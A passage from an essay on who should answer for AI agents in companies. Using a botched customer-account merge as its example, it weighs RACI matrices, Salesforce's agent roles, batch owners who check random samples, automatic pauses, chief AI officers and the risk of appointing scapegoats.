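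None of these surveys measures whether naming an owner leads to fewer mistakes or faster repairs. The closest evidence comes from IBM (2026), which surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026 and reports that organisations with controls built into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than those that relied on manual governance. This is a correlation reported by a company that sells such controls, and it concerns technical controls rather than named people. IBM does not specify in its announcement whether it counted incidents per agent or in total, which matters because the organisations with built-in controls used 16 times as many agents.

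The case for naming an owner therefore rests mostly on argument. A large company could test it by introducing owners in randomly chosen departments first, then comparing how many bad changes each department made and how long it took to stop them.

### Duties split by stage

Many companies already divide up projects with a chart called a *RACI matrix*. Each row is a task, and the letters stand for four ways of being involved in it. The *responsible* person does the work, and the *accountable* person has the final say and answers for the result. *Consulted* people give advice before the work is finished, while *informed* people only hear about it. By convention, each task can have several responsible people but only one accountable person.

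This matrix shows how the wholesale company might have divided the merge.

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the matching rule | Builder | Finance manager | Sales staff | Administrator |
| Test the script on a copy | Builder | Experienced developer | Administrator | Finance manager |
| Run the merge on live accounts | Administrator | Head of sales operations | Developer | Sales and finance staff |
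| Check the invoices afterwards | Finance staff | Finance manager | Builder | Affected customers |

The agent would do much of this work, but it doesn't appear in the matrix, because a company that listed it as responsible would have no one to ask about that task.

One clear advantage of the matrix over the other schemes is that an empty box is easy to see. A manager who had tried to fill in the row for the test would have noticed that it belonged to no one. The matrix also matches each duty to someone who can understand it, and no single person in the merge could have understood all four.

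In exchange, the company loses much of the speed it gained by letting one person do everything. This version of the merge needs a finance manager, a developer, an administrator and the head of sales operations, which is close to the old division of jobs. A company could save their time by naming the builder in every accountable box, but then the matrix would give a false impression of four separate checks.

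A matrix also can't stop anything by itself. An agent with enough permissions can complete the first three rows in minutes, before the finance manager has opened the message about the matching rule. The platform has to enforce the stages, for example by blocking the script until the finance manager has approved the rule.

Salesforce has published its own division of this kind. Salesforce's *Does Your Company Have an AI Accountability Problem?* divides an agent's life into six phases, called plan, build, test, evaluate, observe and improve, and says each should have defined owners. It also lists five roles:

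| Role | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer | Turns business goals into measurable results for agents |
| Agent Builder | Connects the data, writes the instructions and ensures technical quality |
| Agent Tester | Looks for failures before users encounter the agent |
| Agent QA Lead | Diagnoses poor answers before launch and sends each problem to the right person |
| Agent Supervisor | Monitors the live agent and decides when to intervene |

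Salesforce is right to separate building from testing and to insist that someone be responsible for work after the launch. But its scheme covers agents that a company builds once and then runs for months. The builder in the merge used an agent for a single job, whereas Salesforce's "Agent Builder" sets up agents for others to use. The company could have tested and launched its agent as Salesforce recommends and still had nobody to check the builder's instruction that afternoon.

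Salesforce also admits that most companies don't have most of these roles. A small company would probably give several of them to one person, and an Agent Tester who also built the agent would be checking their own work. A large company could fill all five, but it might question hiring five people to look after the agents after replacing four specialists with one builder.

### One owner for a batch or a system

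Romanchuk and Bondar give three options for organisations with too many decisions to review. One is to make someone answer for a whole batch or system, which they say requires the organisation to create new roles and accept some risk across the batch as a whole.

This suits the merge because the 310 mistakes had a common cause. Suppose the agent first produced a list of 4,000 proposed merges, and a batch owner who knew how the customers paid their bills checked 50 of them at random. Since 7.75% of the merges were wrong, the chance of finding at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.9225⁵⁰, or about 98%. At a minute each, checking 50 merges would take less than an hour, while checking the full list would take nearly 67 hours. After finding one pair of wrongly matched branches, the owner could ask the agent to look for others and correct the rule.

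Sampling is much worse at finding rare mistakes. If only three of the 4,000 merges were wrong, the same sample would have less than a 4% chance of including any of them. The batch owner would have to decide in advance whether three wrong merges were acceptable and how the company would put them right.

Romanchuk and Bondar also mention high-frequency trading, where computers trade faster than people can follow. After failures there, regulators introduced "circuit breakers", which halt trading automatically. A batch owner could likewise make the agent pause after 100 merges. If mistakes had occurred at an even rate, about eight accounts would have been wrong by then, and someone could have examined them before the agent continued.

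The scheme can fail if the batch is too large or too varied. Someone who owns "all changes to customer data this quarter" may answer for thousands of unrelated decisions, and a sample of 50 would reveal little about most of them. The scheme also requires control over every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs all the agents from those that span several organisations, none of which can impose controls on the whole system. If part of the merge depended on a supplier's agent, the batch owner could reject the result but might not be able to find out how the agent reached it.

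Romanchuk and Bondar's other two options also have drawbacks. If a company limits agents to the number of changes that people can review, individual approval remains meaningful, but the company loses the speed it wanted from automation. If it gives the software authority to act and accepts liability for any harm, customers may still get their money back, but Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that the vacuum remains for each decision. The finance director would know which budget the compensation came from but would still have nobody to ask about Leeds.

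### A specialist who governs agents

The last scheme creates a job whose main work is supervising agents. Salesforce's Agent Supervisor would read transcripts and watch for poor results. Salesforce argues that agents need supervision because they tend to "drift", giving gradually worse answers without an error message. Its example is an insurer's agent that quotes the wrong deductible because nobody has updated its information for two years.

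A supervisor could prevent much of the harm in that example, because they would have months to notice the agent misinforming customers. The merge, however, took only minutes. A supervisor who reviewed the agent's activity every morning would have checked only after the invoices had disappeared, and might have seen nothing wrong in a log of 4,000 completed merges. A supervisor is therefore useful for agents that run continuously, but needs automatic limits on anything that can do a lot of damage quickly.

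At the top of the company, the specialist may be a chief AI officer. Dayaratna (2026), in *The Chief AI Officer*, argues that companies need a single executive accountable for AI strategy, results, risks and growth. Dayaratna works for the research firm IDC, and Microsoft sponsored the paper. The job title has no settled meaning yet. In Salesforce's scheme, the chief AI officer mainly defines what good performance looks like, a much narrower duty. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026) also describes the role as still changing, and reports that central technology departments are gaining control of AI budgets faster than they gain authority over decisions.

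If one executive answers for every agent, the finance director has somebody to question, and that executive can change the rules for the whole company. But the executive would know even less about the merge than the head of sales operations did. Other people may also become less careful if they think agents are someone else's problem. A builder who would otherwise have checked the matching rule might leave it to the supervisor, who would never see it.

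### A scapegoat appointed in advance?

A critic could say that under all these schemes, companies that can't control their agents will choose someone to blame before anything has gone wrong. That person's job description would then include being what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

IBM's survey provides some evidence for this. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers surveyed said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control, and 70% of the executives said teams were introducing technology faster than the IT department could track. If senior executives have this problem, an administrator named on a register probably has it more severely.

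However, an owner needs only enough control to take reasonable precautions, which is also how British regulators judge senior managers in finance. Managers have never fully controlled their staff, but they still answer for how they train and supervise them. IBM's respondents also had a reason to emphasise their lack of control, since it makes any failure seem less their fault. Many of them could have slowed the introduction of agents, or at least argued for slowing it.

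Naming someone in advance also has an advantage over finding someone to blame afterwards, because the person can object. If asked to own the agent, the head of sales operations can refuse unless it loses its permission to change live accounts. The company then has to restrict the agent, find another owner or overrule the objection. If it overrules the objection, there is a record that a more senior manager knew about the risk and accepted it, and that manager would be the right person to question after the merge.

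This argument depends on the owner being able to refuse. A junior administrator who needs the job may accept any title, and then the objection is correct. The company should call such a person a *contact* instead. Having one contact receive every alert about an agent is still useful, because one person is more likely to respond than a team whose members all expect someone else to. But the contact should answer only for passing on the alert, and the manager who can switch off the agent should answer for the agent.

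The wholesale company would probably do best to combine three of the schemes. The agent would prepare merges but not run them, and a batch owner from the finance department would check the rule and a sample before anything changed. The head of sales operations would own the agent and answer for its permissions. The builder would answer for giving a clear instruction and for reporting honestly what they hadn't been able to check. This arrangement would add perhaps two hours to a merge that took minutes, which seems reasonable for changing 4,000 customers' accounts but would be excessive for correcting one misspelt name.

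The company could then ask its owners when they last stopped or restricted an agent, and what happened next. An owner who has never done so may have been lucky or may have a very good agent. If several owners tried and their managers overruled them each time, the critic is right about that company.
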